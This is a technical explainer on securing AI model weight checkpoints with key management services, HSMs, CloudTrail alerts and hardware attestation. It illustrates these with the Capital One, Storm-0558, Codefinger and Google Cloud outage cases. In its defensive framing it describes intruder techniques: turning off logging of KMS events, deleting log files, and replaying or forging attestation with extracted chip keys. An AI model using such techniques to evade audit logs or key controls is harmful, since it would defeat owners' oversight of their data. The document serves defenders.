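An HSM helps much more against key theft. In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read email at about two dozen organizations, including the US State Department. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which prove to a mail server that a user has logged in. With the key, it could forge tokens on its own machines. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate error let it work for government ones too. The US government's Cyber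 Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key.

Thompson had to request every file from AWS, using credentials that AWS or the bank could revoke. Storm-0558 had a Microsoft signing key and signed forged tokens itself, so Microsoft had no record of the signing and no signing permission to revoke. If the key had existed only inside an HSM, the group would have needed access to the signing system for every new token. Microsoft has since moved these signing keys into HSMs.

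An intruder can use valid credentials, as in the Capital One breach, to obtain a checkpoint's data key. He can then use the key without further permission, as Storm-0558 did with a stolen Microsoft signing key. He is in a stronger position than Storm-0558, because Microsoft could make its servers reject the signing key, whereas a thief who has the data key and the encrypted shards can decrypt them without the owner's servers.

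### What the owner can save by cutting off access

Suppose a training run has left 500 checkpoints, each with its own data key wrapped under the same root key. If the root key were in an ordinary file, an intruder who copied it could unwrap all 500 data keys, and those of later checkpoints for as long as the owner kept using that root key. If an HSM holds the root key, the intruder can unwrap data keys only while his credentials work.

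This may not protect the existing data keys. At the lower default quota of 10,000 requests per second, KMS can unwrap 500 keys in a twentieth of a second. But the shards total 400 TB, which would take 3.7 days of continuous downloading at 10 gigabits per second. If the owner notices after one day and withdraws the intruder's access to both KMS and S3, the intruder will have copied about 135 of the 500 checkpoints.

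The owner then has to find out which data keys the intruder holds, because the intruder could use them to decrypt a backup of the shards if he later found one. If the labels identify each checkpoint, the owner can use the KMS log to identify these keys, then re-encrypt only the affected checkpoints under new data keys and delete the old copies, rather than doing this for all 400 TB. If the root key were stored in a file, the owner would have no log of which data keys it had been used to decrypt.

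### Restricting who can use the root key

The most basic control is to give permission to use a key only to the roles that need it. If Capital One's files were encrypted under KMS keys, denying the firewall's role permission to use those keys would have prevented S3 from decrypting the files for that role. The owner of the example checkpoint might allow three roles, for training, evaluation and serving, but an intruder who takes over any of them can still get the data key.

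One safeguard is to separate the root key's administrators from its users. An administrator can change the key policy or disable the key, while a job can only use it. AWS recommends a similar division for keys that protect log files, allowing the logging service to encrypt and named users to decrypt. An administrator can still give himself permission to decrypt, but the policy change leaves a distinctive record. The separation does nothing against an ordinary user who already has that permission.

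A key policy can set conditions on the encryption context. If it limits an evaluation job to the label "step = 10000", an intruder with that job's credentials can open that checkpoint but not the other 499.

**Conditions on the network.** The owner can accept requests only from the company's own network. Thompson's commands came from a VPN and from Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, so a condition of this kind on the role might have stopped her from copying files directly. It wouldn't stop malicious code on a server inside the network. If S3 does the encryption, the owner also has to restrict access to the bucket, because it is S3 that contacts KMS. (Policies can also require attestation, which the Weight Custody Manifest case covers.)

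The owner can limit how long a job has permission to use the key by creating a grant when the job starts and removing it when the job ends, as SageMaker does. Credentials stolen from a finished job are then useless. But an intruder needs only one request during the job to get the data key, which doesn't expire with the grant. Short-lived credentials have a similar weakness, because an attacker with continuing access can fetch new ones, as the security research firm Securosis pointed out after the Capital One breach.

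KMS's request quotas are far too high to stop a theft, and even a much lower limit in an external key store's proxy would let through the one request a thief needs. Limiting how fast data leaves the network is more promising because the weights are so large. At 10 megabits per second, a compromised server would need more than a week to send 800 GB. The limit also has to cover downloads from S3, or the intruder can fetch the encrypted shards there and send only the 32-byte key through the server.

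**Two-person approval.** KMS has no setting that requires two people to approve a Decrypt request, but an owner can build a small service that holds the only permission to decrypt and waits for two approvals. This suits the 499 old checkpoints, which jobs rarely need. For the checkpoint in daily use, people can approve a deployment in advance, but they can't approve each server's request. An intruder who compromises an approved server can therefore get the checkpoint decrypted, and so can an insider who gives a colleague a plausible reason. The service also becomes a target, since whoever controls it can use the root key without either approver.

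Most of these controls reduce the number of checkpoints or machines that one set of credentials can reach. None stops misuse by a job that is authorized to read the checkpoint and runs on the right machine at the right time. The owner can detect that misuse only by examining what the job does.

### Reading a Decrypt record

CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records calls to KMS, including those that other AWS services make on a customer's behalf. AWS publishes a sample record for a Decrypt request by a user named Alice. The table describes the record's fields, with related fields combined.

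| Field | Value in the sample | What the checkpoint's owner can learn |
|---|---|---|
| userIdentity | User Alice, with an account number and access key ID | Whose credentials made the request, but not who was using them |
| eventTime | 20 May 2025, 20:45:00 UTC | When the request finished |
| eventSource, eventName, awsRegion | KMS, Decrypt, us-west-2 | Which service did what, and where |
| sourceIPAddress | 192.0.2.0 | The network address of the request, which may belong to a VPN |
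| userAgent | AWS Internal | The software that made the request, according to the caller |
| requestParameters | The algorithm, the root key's ID and the labels "Department: Engineering, Project: Alpha" | Which root key was needed and, if the labels are specific enough, which checkpoint |
| responseElements | Null | Nothing, because AWS leaves out the response |
| additionalEventData | An ID for the key material | Which version of the root key the HSM used |
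| requestID, eventID | Two long identifiers | How to match this record with others |
| readOnly | True | That CloudTrail classes the request as a read, which affects whether the owner's log keeps it |
| resources, recipientAccountId | The root key and an account number | Which key the request used and which account received the record |
| eventType, managementEvent, eventCategory, eventVersion | An API call, a management event, format 1.11 | How to sort and parse the record |
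| tlsDetails | TLS 1.2, the cipher and the KMS address | How the caller's connection was encrypted |

The record has no errorCode field, so the request succeeded. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* states that eventTime comes from the clock on the AWS host that received the request. An intruder therefore can't backdate a record by changing the clock on his own machine.

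AWS sensibly leaves both the wrapped key and the plaintext data key out of the record, since otherwise anyone who could read the log could decrypt the checkpoints. The labels are then the only clue to which data key the caller received. From Alice's labels, the owner would know that she had unwrapped a key from Project Alpha, but not whether it was for the checkpoint from step 10,000 or step 9,000. Labels for the model and the step are worth adding for the log alone.

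For a root key in an external key store, the record also contains the external key's ID. The owner's proxy can keep its own log of requests, and the owner can compare it with CloudTrail's by request ID. The proxy's log gives the owner some evidence that doesn't depend on AWS.

### What the KMS log misses

A Decrypt record shows that a caller received a data key, but not what the caller did with it. The caller may have decrypted one shard or all 160, or sent the key to someone else. If a server copies the weights to another server's GPUs, or to an intruder's disk, KMS isn't involved, so CloudTrail records no KMS event.

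The record also has no field for the amount of data. Such a field would be of little use, because the HSM returns a 32-byte key whether that key protects a single tensor or 800 GB.

Cached data keys and S3 Bucket Keys leave fewer records still, because most reads then don't call KMS. With a Bucket Key, an intruder who uses the same role as the servers might leave no KMS record.

S3's records fill part of this gap. CloudTrail can log each file that S3 sends, with the caller's identity, and AWS lists a field for the bytes transferred out. An owner could add up these bytes and see that someone had downloaded 800 GB. But AWS's *Logging data events* explains that CloudTrail doesn't record such reads by default and charges extra to do so. The records also cover only S3, so they wouldn't show a thief copying the shards from a server's local disk.

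This kind of log exposed the Storm-0558 intrusion. Microsoft had no record of the forged signatures, but its mail service could record which messages a user's session had opened. At the time, customers needed a more expensive licence to get those records. The State Department had one, and an alert its staff had written led them to the intrusion in June 2023, about a month after it began.

Failed calls can also be missing from the owner's log. According to AWS, if a caller from another AWS account tries to use the root key and KMS refuses, CloudTrail records the attempt only in the caller's account. An intruder could therefore test from their own account whether a mistake in the key policy gives them access, and the owner would see no record until an attempt succeeded.

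Owners often remove useful records to save money. AWS's *Logging management events* states that operations such as Encrypt, Decrypt and GenerateDataKey typically make up more than 99 percent of KMS events. An owner can exclude all KMS events from a trail, which is CloudTrail's long-term log, or keep only write events. Keeping only write events retains the deletion of a root key but drops every Decrypt request, and those requests are the records that would reveal the theft of a checkpoint. One article on AWS re:Post, AWS's community site, recommends excluding KMS read events if they aren't required.

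### An alert for the example

Capital One had the records it needed to detect the theft. Its logs showed the firewall's role listing buckets on 22 March, from addresses that Martini believed to be part of Tor. According to the bank, the role didn't normally do this. But nobody at the bank discovered the theft until the email in July. The OCC, which regulates national banks in the United States, fined the bank $80 million in its *Consent Order* (2020). It found that the bank had lacked adequate controls against data loss and "effective dispositioning of alerts", meaning a reliable way to decide what to do about each alert. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order doesn't include whether the theft itself had set off an alert.

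An alert on the number of Decrypt requests would be easy to build but weak. When 1,000 servers load the example checkpoint with one data key, they make 1,000 requests, and an intruder adds only one more. CloudTrail Insights, which looks for unusual rates of calls and errors, is unlikely to detect a 0.1 percent increase.

It is better to compare each request with the work that the company had planned. Suppose the scheduler gives every job a unique name and the job uses that name when it assumes its role, so that the name appears in userIdentity. The owner can then check every Decrypt record under the checkpoint root key as follows:

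1. The role must be the one for training, evaluation or serving, and the address must belong to the company's network. Any exception alerts the security team at once.
2. The scheduler must have started a job with that name, and the job's configuration must contain the same model and step as the labels.
3. The number of unwraps for the job must not exceed the number of machines it runs on, with an allowance for restarts.
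4. If S3's read records are on, the bytes sent to the job must not exceed 810 GB per machine for each load.

The first rule would probably have caught Thompson. The third can catch a thief who steals a running job's credentials and uses them from inside the network, because his request exceeds the expected number. If the servers renew a cached key every minute, the owner has to allow about ten unwraps per machine for a 10-minute load, and one extra request is harder to notice. The fourth rule can find someone who downloads the shards again, but it requires processing 8 million records each time the fleet loads the checkpoint in 100 MB parts.

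None of the four rules catches malicious code that waits for the job it runs in to load the weights, because that job makes the expected number of requests and downloads the expected amount of data. To catch it, the owner would have to notice the weights leaving the machine.

False alarms can make a good rule useless. Suppose the company's machines make 5,000 unwraps a day and one in a thousand doesn't match a job, because a server restarted, a record arrived late or an engineer ran a test by hand. The team would get five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year, and perhaps one real theft in several years. People soon stop investigating alarms like these. If the company stops manual tests and waits a few minutes before comparing the records, it might reduce the mismatches to one in ten thousand, or one alarm every two days, which is few enough for the team to investigate each one.

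However, waiting gives a thief more time to copy the checkpoint. CloudTrail alone usually takes several minutes to deliver a record, and a machine with a 100-gigabit connection can download the whole checkpoint in 64 seconds. An alert is fast enough to interrupt a thief on a 1-gigabit connection, who needs 1.8 hours, but too slow to stop one who first copies the files to a hijacked machine in the same data center.

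The owner could have software automatically withdraw a job's permissions when the job breaks the first rule. A false alarm would disrupt only new loads, because servers that have already loaded the weights keep running. The software should cut off only that job, not the whole role, or an intruder could stop every deployment by deliberately triggering the alert.

### Tampering with the log

An intruder with enough permissions may try to hide the evidence. Thompson also used her victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency and, according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling, deleted the traces of the mining from their logs. She didn't erase the records of the data theft at Capital One, and the FBI later used them to reconstruct the theft.

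A trail writes its log files to an S3 bucket. If the administrators of the root key can also delete files from that bucket, one of them could unwrap a data key and delete the record of it. The owner should keep the logs in a separate account with different administrators and set the bucket to block deletion for a fixed period.

A subtler method is to stop the trail from recording KMS events. Someone with permission to change the trail can exclude these events, unwrap the data keys and then restore the setting. AWS warns that the trail can't recover the events it missed. The change itself leaves a PutEventSelectors record, so the owner should set an alert for it, as well as for key policy changes and for new grants that the scheduler didn't request. These events are rare enough to check individually.

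CloudTrail also keeps an event history, which AWS describes as immutable, covering the past 90 days of management events in each region. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, customers can't exclude KMS events from it. An owner who finds a gap in a trail can therefore look there for missing Decrypt records from the past 90 days. At Capital One, the events of 22 March would have dropped out of the history by 20 June, almost four weeks before the email arrived.

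To notice a gap in the log quickly, the owner can have a small program unwrap a harmless test key once a minute and check that each request is recorded. This costs 13 cents a month at KMS's prices. If the test records stop, the log has failed or someone has turned it off, and the owner should assume for now that other Decrypt requests are also going unrecorded.

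## Weight Custody Manifest and releasing keys only to verified machines

Thompson used Capital One's credentials from her own computer, and AWS accepted them because a credential carries no information about the machine using it. A key service can also require attestation (signed evidence of the machine's software) and unwrap the data key only for software the owner has approved. In September 2026, OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that uses attestation to control weights after they leave the developer's servers. AWS KMS and NVIDIA's designs for protected GPU servers offer similar checks.

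### How a machine proves what it is running

Attestation depends on a measurement, which is a hash of the machine's software. In a common method, the machine hashes each component before running it and combines the result with everything it has measured so far:

new measurement = SHA-384(old measurement ‖ SHA-384(component))

SHA-384 is a hash function with a 48-byte output. Software can add to the measurement but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that starts later can't restore the value the approved software would have produced. A different kernel, driver or serving program produces a different final value.

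The hardware then signs the measurement with a key that no software can read. NVIDIA fuses such a key into each Blackwell GPU at the factory and says the key is never exposed to firmware or the host machine. A remote service can check the signature using the manufacturer's certificates.

Attestation alone wouldn't stop an administrator from reading the data key from memory after the approved program received it. The program therefore runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's operating system and administrators can't read it.

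### The exchange between the workload and the key broker

Suppose a bank wants to run the example model, with its 800 GB of weights, on its own servers. A contract can forbid the bank to copy the weights, but once they arrive the developer has no technical way to enforce it. Under WCM, the developer delivers encrypted shards and signs a set of conditions for decrypting them. As with CryptoTensors, a key broker enforces the conditions. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* outlines the exchange, which would work like this for the bank:

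1. The serving program, inside its confidential virtual machine, asks the broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
2. The virtual machine supplies a public key for the reply. The processor signs evidence that contains the challenge, the measurement and this public key. If the developer's conditions require it, the GPU supplies evidence for the same launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, looks for revoked certificates, and makes sure that the evidence is fresh and matches the conditions.
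4. If every check succeeds, the broker encrypts the data key with the public key from the evidence, a step called sealing. Otherwise it sends no key.

In simplified notation:

evidence = Sign(chip's key, challenge ‖ measurement ‖ public key)

sealed data key = Encrypt(public key, data key)

The challenge stops the bank from recording an approved machine's evidence and replaying it after changing the software. The public key stops an administrator from obtaining the key by intercepting the reply. If he forwards genuine evidence unchanged, only the virtual machine that produced it can open the sealed key, and if he substitutes his own public key, the signature becomes invalid.

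The broker can keep its data keys wrapped under a root key in an HSM, but the exchange also works if it keeps them in an ordinary file. Even with an HSM, the broker's software checks the evidence, so an intruder who took over the broker could have the HSM unwrap a data key and then seal it to any machine, much as a corrupt service host could in AWS KMS.

OPAQUE says the developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. This should stop the bank from loading the model again, but a server that already has the weights on its GPUs no longer needs the key. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. To end a session already running, the developer would have to build a check into the approved software, for instance one that erases the weights unless the broker renews permission every hour.

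### OPAQUE's hardware runs and its public tests

OPAQUE released WCM as a developer preview, with a specification, a Python library and a public test suite. The company reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Azure and Google Cloud. These self-reported runs are the only evidence so far that the exchange works with real chips. An H100 with 80 GB of memory could hold only a tenth of the example's weights, so the bank would need a group of GPUs, and the broker would have to verify each one.

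The public test suite doesn't reproduce the hardware runs. According to Help Net Security, its 91 checks use synthetic evidence and certificate roots, and they don't cryptographically verify GPUs. The quickstart demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 checks shows that the code's logic handles the test cases correctly, but a developer could still deploy it with GPUs whose evidence nobody has verified.

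OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its library produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps with measurements because a developer can compile the published source and confirm that the result matches the package the bank installed. The source could still contain errors.

### A measurement in an AWS key policy

AWS KMS can make the same kind of check as part of the root key's policy, using evidence from either a Nitro Enclave or NitroTPM. A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine inside a customer's larger one, with no permanent storage and no network connection of its own. It can't use GPUs, so it suits a small program that unwraps keys or encrypts shards. For a GPU server, the owner can use NitroTPM, a virtual security chip that stores measurements of the startup software in numbered registers.

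In both cases the job attaches its attestation document to the Decrypt request, as described in the AWS KMS case. The owner could give the serving role permission to decrypt with this condition:

```
"Condition": {
  "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": "7c1f...a93e"
  }
}
```

PCR4 is register 4, which covers the machine's boot code. The invented value stands in for a full hash of 96 hexadecimal digits. If the boot code contains a hash of a read-only file system and will not run with any other, the register also indirectly covers the serving program on that file system.

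Suppose the owner fixes a bug in the serving program. The file system's hash changes, which changes the boot code, and the new image measures as "d20b...51f6". KMS refuses every server that starts from it. The owner has to add the new value to the policy next to the old one, replace the software on all 1,000 servers, and then remove the old value. Removing it too early locks out servers that still run the old image. If the owner forgets to remove it, an intruder who can start machines in the account can boot the old image and use the bug to get the data key.

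For enclaves, the owner can avoid these policy changes by testing register 8, which identifies the certificate that signed the image. Updates are then easy because any image signed with that certificate passes, but this includes every old image the owner ever signed with it. An exact measurement is safer for a finished model, whose serving software changes at planned times.

The condition has no effect if another statement in the policy lets the same role decrypt without it, because one statement granting permission is enough. The condition also rules out S3's server-side encryption for these shards, because S3 would call KMS itself and the attested machine would never have to present its evidence.

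AWS both signs and checks the Nitro evidence, so this arrangement helps against intruders and the owner's own staff but gives no independent protection against AWS. A NitroTPM document also doesn't attest to the internal state of an NVIDIA GPU.

### NVIDIA's key broker

NVIDIA's designs treat the cloud provider, the host's operating system and its administrators as untrusted. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the work between the model's developer, who builds and signs the virtual machine image and writes the key-release policy, and the operator, who configures the hardware and starts the virtual machine. A verifier compares evidence from the processor, the GPU and the image with approved reference values. The Key Broker Service releases the key only after confirming both the verifier's result and the requester's identity.

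The table lists the grounds on which the verifier rejects a machine, with an example of what each check can stop.

| Reason for rejection | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|
| Stale evidence | The operator replays evidence from before he changed the software |
| Unexpected firmware | The machine runs firmware with a known flaw |
| Unexpected guest measurements | The image contains an extra program that copies the weights |
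| Disabled security features | The host can read the virtual machine's memory |
| Revoked certificates or related data | The broker trusts a chip that its maker no longer vouches for |
| Unapproved GPU state | The weights go to a GPU with its protection turned off |

A developer using WCM could also test each row on the customer's servers by creating the fault and confirming that the broker refuses the key.

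Under NVIDIA's instructions, the developer uploads the model keys to an on-premises KMS. If that KMS is at the bank, the bank's administrators may be able to change the release policy or read the keys directly, and attestation would then protect very little. An HSM helps if the developer controls its administrator accounts and only a broker the developer trusts can ask it to unwrap keys. Alternatively, the developer can run the broker on its own premises, but each of the bank's servers must then connect to it at startup.

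NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies the same principle to Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers across many machines. The Confidential Containers project puts each group of containers in its own small confidential virtual machine. An agent inside that machine requests the model key from the broker, so developers don't have to rewrite their serving programs.

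Commercial key managers are starting to connect to this system. Fortanix (2026) announced in October that it was developing open-source plugins through which its key manager would release keys to Confidential Containers only after attestation. The company advertises Level 3 certification under FIPS 140-2, which has been superseded, so a buyer who needs certification should ask for the certificate number.

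Confidential computing slows a running model only slightly. NVIDIA tested the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in a 1-byte format on its HGX B300 servers. Output fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. These are the manufacturer's own results, and they exclude loading time. NVIDIA acknowledges that encryption reduces the bandwidth between processor and GPU, and the 800 GB have to cross that link when a server starts.

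### Attacks that attestation stops

An intruder who steals the serving role's credentials and calls the key service from a laptop now gets no key, because the laptop can't produce evidence with the approved measurement. The key service also refuses an intruder who calls from a hijacked server inside the company's network, which a rule about network addresses wouldn't catch. An administrator who starts an altered image on an approved server gets no key either.

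The benefit depends on how often the software changes. A company can approve one serving image and use it for weeks, whereas researchers may edit their evaluation code several times a day. If the approved image loads that code from a shared folder, changing the code doesn't change the image's measurement, so a malicious script in the folder can get the weights even though attestation succeeds. If the image includes the code, someone has to approve a new measurement after every edit. Evaluation made up 57 percent of the checkpoint loads that Wan and colleagues counted at ByteDance, so a company that attests only its serving machines could leave most of its loads without this protection.

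Copying weights directly between GPUs, as FlashBoot does, also bypasses the broker, so the sending server would have to check the receiving server's evidence itself.

### Approved software, permissive policies and extracted keys

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't test whether it is safe. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the risks that Confidential Containers don't cover. If a bug in the approved serving program lets a user run commands through a specially written request, those commands run inside the protected memory, next to the decrypted weights. The measurement doesn't change if the attacker alters only the running program, and the broker has usually finished its checks by then. A developer can reduce the damage by approving only images that have no remote login and can't open outbound connections, so an attacker has no quick way to send 800 GB out.

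A permissive policy can undo the protection without any attack on the software. For example, if a broker accepts any genuine confidential processor and ignores the measurement, an intruder can rent such a machine and run his own program on it. Debugging is another common source of trouble. A Nitro Enclave in debug mode reports zeros in place of its measurements. If an engineer adds that value to the policy for a test and forgets to remove it, the policy allows every enclave in debug mode, whatever software it runs.

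An attacker who extracts the signing key from a chip can defeat the scheme. They request a fresh challenge, combine the approved software's measurement with their own public key, and sign the result on an ordinary computer. As Help Net Security points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether someone has extracted the key from the hardware. The broker's check for revoked certificates helps only after the manufacturer has learned of the theft. In 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated physical attacks on attestation hardware, and some of these attacks extracted signing keys.

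Such attacks matter most in the situation OPAQUE designed WCM for, where the customer owns the servers. An outsider would have to get into a guarded data center to open one of AWS's servers, but the bank in the example can take apart its own at leisure. A developer can make the attack harder by requiring evidence from both the processor and the GPU, and by listing the individual chips that may receive the key, so that the attacker needs the signing key of a listed chip. If a customer has the skill and motive to attack its own hardware, the developer still has to rely on the contract or keep the most valuable models on servers the customer can't touch.

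## Codefinger, deleted keys and key-service outages

The controls in the earlier cases make a data key harder to get, and sometimes the owner can't get it either. If an owner permanently loses a root key, every checkpoint whose data key depends on that root key alone is lost too. For a training run with 500 checkpoints, that is 400 TB. An owner can also lose a checkpoint without losing any key if an attacker with write access to the storage encrypts the files a second time.

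### The Codefinger campaign

Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), published on 13 January, disclosed a ransom campaign of this kind. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, named the attacker Codefinger. It had warned its customers on 18 December in its *AWS S3 Encryption Ransomware Threat Bulletin* (2024).

Codefinger used AWS access keys (login credentials, not encryption keys) that had become public and that let it read and write files in S3. It then encrypted files with a key it had generated itself, using an S3 feature called server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C). With SSE-C, the caller sends a 256-bit key with each request. S3 encrypts the file with that key but doesn't store the key, so every later reader has to send the same one.

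AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* describes large numbers of copy operations that overwrote customers' files with versions encrypted under a new key. AWS reported an increase in this activity but gave no figure. According to Halcyon, Codefinger also set the files to be deleted within seven days and left a ransom note in each affected directory, warning that any change to the account's permissions would end negotiations. Halcyon knew of two victims. SC Media's *AWS S3 buckets subjected to Codefinger encryption attacks* describes the targets as software developers.

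Envelope encryption would not have protected a checkpoint from this attack. If the owner had encrypted the 160 shards before uploading them, each file would afterwards have two layers:

stored file = Encrypt(attacker's key, Encrypt(data key, shard))

The HSM could still unwrap the data key, but that key decrypts only the inner layer of encryption. The attacker doesn't need permission to use the root key, because the attack doesn't require reading the weights.

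If S3 had encrypted the shards under a KMS key, it would have had to decrypt them before re-encrypting them. The stolen credentials would have needed permission to use the root key, so a strict key policy could have blocked the re-encryption. The same credentials could still have been used to delete the shards or overwrite them with random data, which would have caused the owner the same loss but left the attacker with nothing to sell.

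Limits on outgoing traffic, which can slow the theft of a checkpoint, don't help here either. S3 makes the copies itself, so the 800 GB never leave AWS.

### Why AWS could not recover the files

S3 had discarded the attacker's key after each request. CloudTrail recorded only an HMAC, or keyed hash, of the key, which can confirm a correct guess but can't be used to compute the key. At a billion billion guesses per second, searching half of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys would take more than 10⁵¹ years. AWS designed SSE-C to leave the key only with whoever supplies it, which in this case was Codefinger.

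Halcyon knew of no way to recover the data without paying, but this holds only if the owner had no other copy. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) notes that victims could restore their files if they had turned on versioning, which makes S3 keep the old version of a file when someone overwrites it.

CloudTrail logs could have given some warning. By default, they don't record the copying of individual files, as discussed in the Capital One case, but they do record changes to a bucket's deletion rules. People rarely change those rules on a bucket of checkpoints, so an alert on such changes would cause few false alarms. The alert might come too late to prevent the encryption, but it would leave up to seven days to save any older versions.

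### AWS's changes to customer-provided keys

AWS first added automatic defences. It says these stopped a high percentage of attempts but gives no figure, and it concedes that it can't reliably tell a customer's valid use of SSE-C from an attacker's. It advised customers to replace long-lived access keys with short-lived credentials, keep second copies, monitor access and block SSE-C if they didn't need it.

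Blocking SSE-C originally required writing a policy. AWS announced a simple setting for it in November 2025 (*Amazon S3 adds new bucket-level setting to standardize encryption types*, 2025) and made the block the default from 6 April 2026 (*Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice*, 2026). AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* reports that the change reached 37 regions that month, leaving out only Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. If a bucket blocks SSE-C, S3 rejects any upload or copy that specifies it.

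AWS blocked SSE-C on all existing buckets in accounts that contained no SSE-C files, but left existing buckets unchanged in accounts that contained even one. A victim who had kept files that Codefinger encrypted would therefore have counted as an SSE-C user, and the victim's old buckets would still be vulnerable to the same attack.

AWS's *Advanced notice* justifies the change by arguing that SSE-C lost its practical security benefit in November 2014, five months after its introduction, when AWS KMS began offering keys that customers control without having to send them. That argument is fair for most checkpoints. The notice doesn't mention ransomware as a reason, but its argument had applied for eleven years before AWS acted on it, so the ransom campaign probably influenced the timing.

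Anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can override the default and turn SSE-C back on. An owner with many accounts can prevent this with an organization-wide policy that an administrator of a single account can't override. But no setting stops an intruder who downloads the shards, encrypts them with ordinary software and uploads the result. Halcyon warns that the other large cloud providers have similar features that attackers could abuse.

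### Deleting a root key by mistake or on purpose

An administrator can do more damage than Codefinger with a single request to delete a root key. The three largest cloud providers therefore delay permanent key deletion, though their rules differ.

| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an administrator deletes | A root key | One version of a root key | A root key or a whole vault of keys |
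| Wait before permanent deletion | 7 to 30 days, 30 by default | Usually 24 hours to 120 days, 30 days by default | 7 to 90 days, 90 by default |
| Who sets the length | Whoever requests the deletion | Whoever created the key | Whoever created the vault |
| Does the key work during the wait? | No | No | No |
| Who can cancel | Anyone with permission to cancel deletions | Anyone with permission to restore key versions | Anyone with permission to recover deleted keys |
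| Can an administrator shorten the wait? | Yes, to 7 days, by cancelling and starting again | No | Yes, by purging the key, unless purge protection is on |

Azure's purge protection is the strongest of these safeguards. It prevents anyone, including Microsoft, from permanently erasing a deleted key before the retention period ends, and nobody can turn it off once it is enabled. Without it, an intruder with enough permissions can delete a key and then purge it immediately, making the deletion permanent.

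On AWS, an intruder with an administrator's credentials can schedule a key for deletion with only a 7-day wait at the start of a long holiday. The owner can prevent this with a policy that denies deletion to everyone except a rarely used role, or one that refuses any wait shorter than 30 days. Giving more people permission to cancel a deletion than to request one also helps, because a needless cancellation does little harm. After a cancellation, AWS and Google both leave the key disabled, so someone has to enable it.

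The wait also helps show whether anyone still needs the key. A root key scheduled for deletion stops working immediately, so a job that requests a data key fails and somebody investigates. But if the owner reads an old checkpoint only once a year, for an audit, the 30 days will probably pass without a request. Disabling the key for a year before deleting it is safer. The owner can also search the log for Decrypt requests, but there won't be any for a checkpoint that nobody has read.

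If the deletion becomes permanent, the weights may still exist on GPUs. A training job that is still running can save a new checkpoint, including the optimizer state, under a new root key. Serving machines hold only the finished weights, which are enough to save the model but not to resume its training. The owner should therefore stop all planned restarts as soon as anyone discovers the loss.

The safeguards also preserve an intruder's access. Suppose an owner deletes a root key because an employee has been unwrapping data keys for a competitor. Until the waiting period ends, anyone with permission to cancel the deletion can restore the key and use it. A shorter wait reduces this risk but leaves less time to reverse an accidental deletion, and the owner of a Google key or an Azure vault has to choose the length years before knowing which problem will occur.

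### Expired imports and lost HSM backups

The waiting period doesn't protect key material that the owner imported into AWS KMS. The owner can give this material an expiry date, when KMS deletes it and stops unwrapping data keys. An expiry date is useful for a short project, but if a checkpoint has to last ten years, the owner may forget the date and cause an outage.

Importing the same key material again makes the key usable, but AWS keeps no copy of deleted material, so the owner needs a backup. If an engineer generates the key on a laptop, imports it and then erases the laptop, KMS holds the only copy and will delete it on the expiry date. The owner should test the backup before setting an expiry date, and set an alarm for several weeks before that date.

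Owners of dedicated HSMs also have to look after backups. An HSM backup is encrypted, so restoring it requires the file, the credentials that unlock it (often spread over several smart cards) and a compatible module. Losing any of the three is as bad as losing the key. If a company keeps the file in two data centers but all the smart cards in one safe, that safe is a single point of failure.

AWS backs up a CloudHSM cluster about once a day and by default deletes each backup after 90 days. If a training job creates a root key in the morning and the cluster's only module fails that afternoon, no backup contains the key. A second module prevents this loss because it holds a copy. It doesn't protect against an administrator deleting a key by mistake, because the deletion applies to both modules. The key then survives only in older backups, the last of which is deleted after 90 days.

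### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

An outage makes keys unavailable without destroying them. On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud services rejected requests from customers around the world for up to three hours. Google's first summary, copied in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), lists Cloud KMS, Cloud Storage and the permission system among the affected products.

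Google's full report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to Service Control, not the key service. Service Control checks each request's authorization, policies and quota before it reaches a Google service. On 29 May, Google added code to it for a new quota check. The code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, which no test included. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, someone made such a change with blank fields. Google's database copied the change to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed and restarted repeatedly.

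Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had finished switching off the faulty code within 40. By 12:48, every region except one had recovered. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, the restarting programs all read the same database at once and overloaded it, which delayed recovery until 13:49. The full report puts the recovery time there at up to 2 hours 40 minutes, slightly less than the first summary did.

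Neither account suggests that an HSM failed or that Google lost a key. The keys were intact, but a check rejected requests, so a job that needed its data key still could not get it. Existing virtual machines continued to run, so the outage would have disrupted a training cluster only when it had to restart or save.

One of Google's planned repairs is to make Service Control "fail open", so that it still lets requests through when one of its checks breaks. Google's report doesn't specify which checks will change. Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, but a permission check for a root key has to fail closed, because otherwise the key service would unwrap data keys for anyone when the check broke. Owners who want that protection have to accept that a broken permission check makes their keys unavailable.

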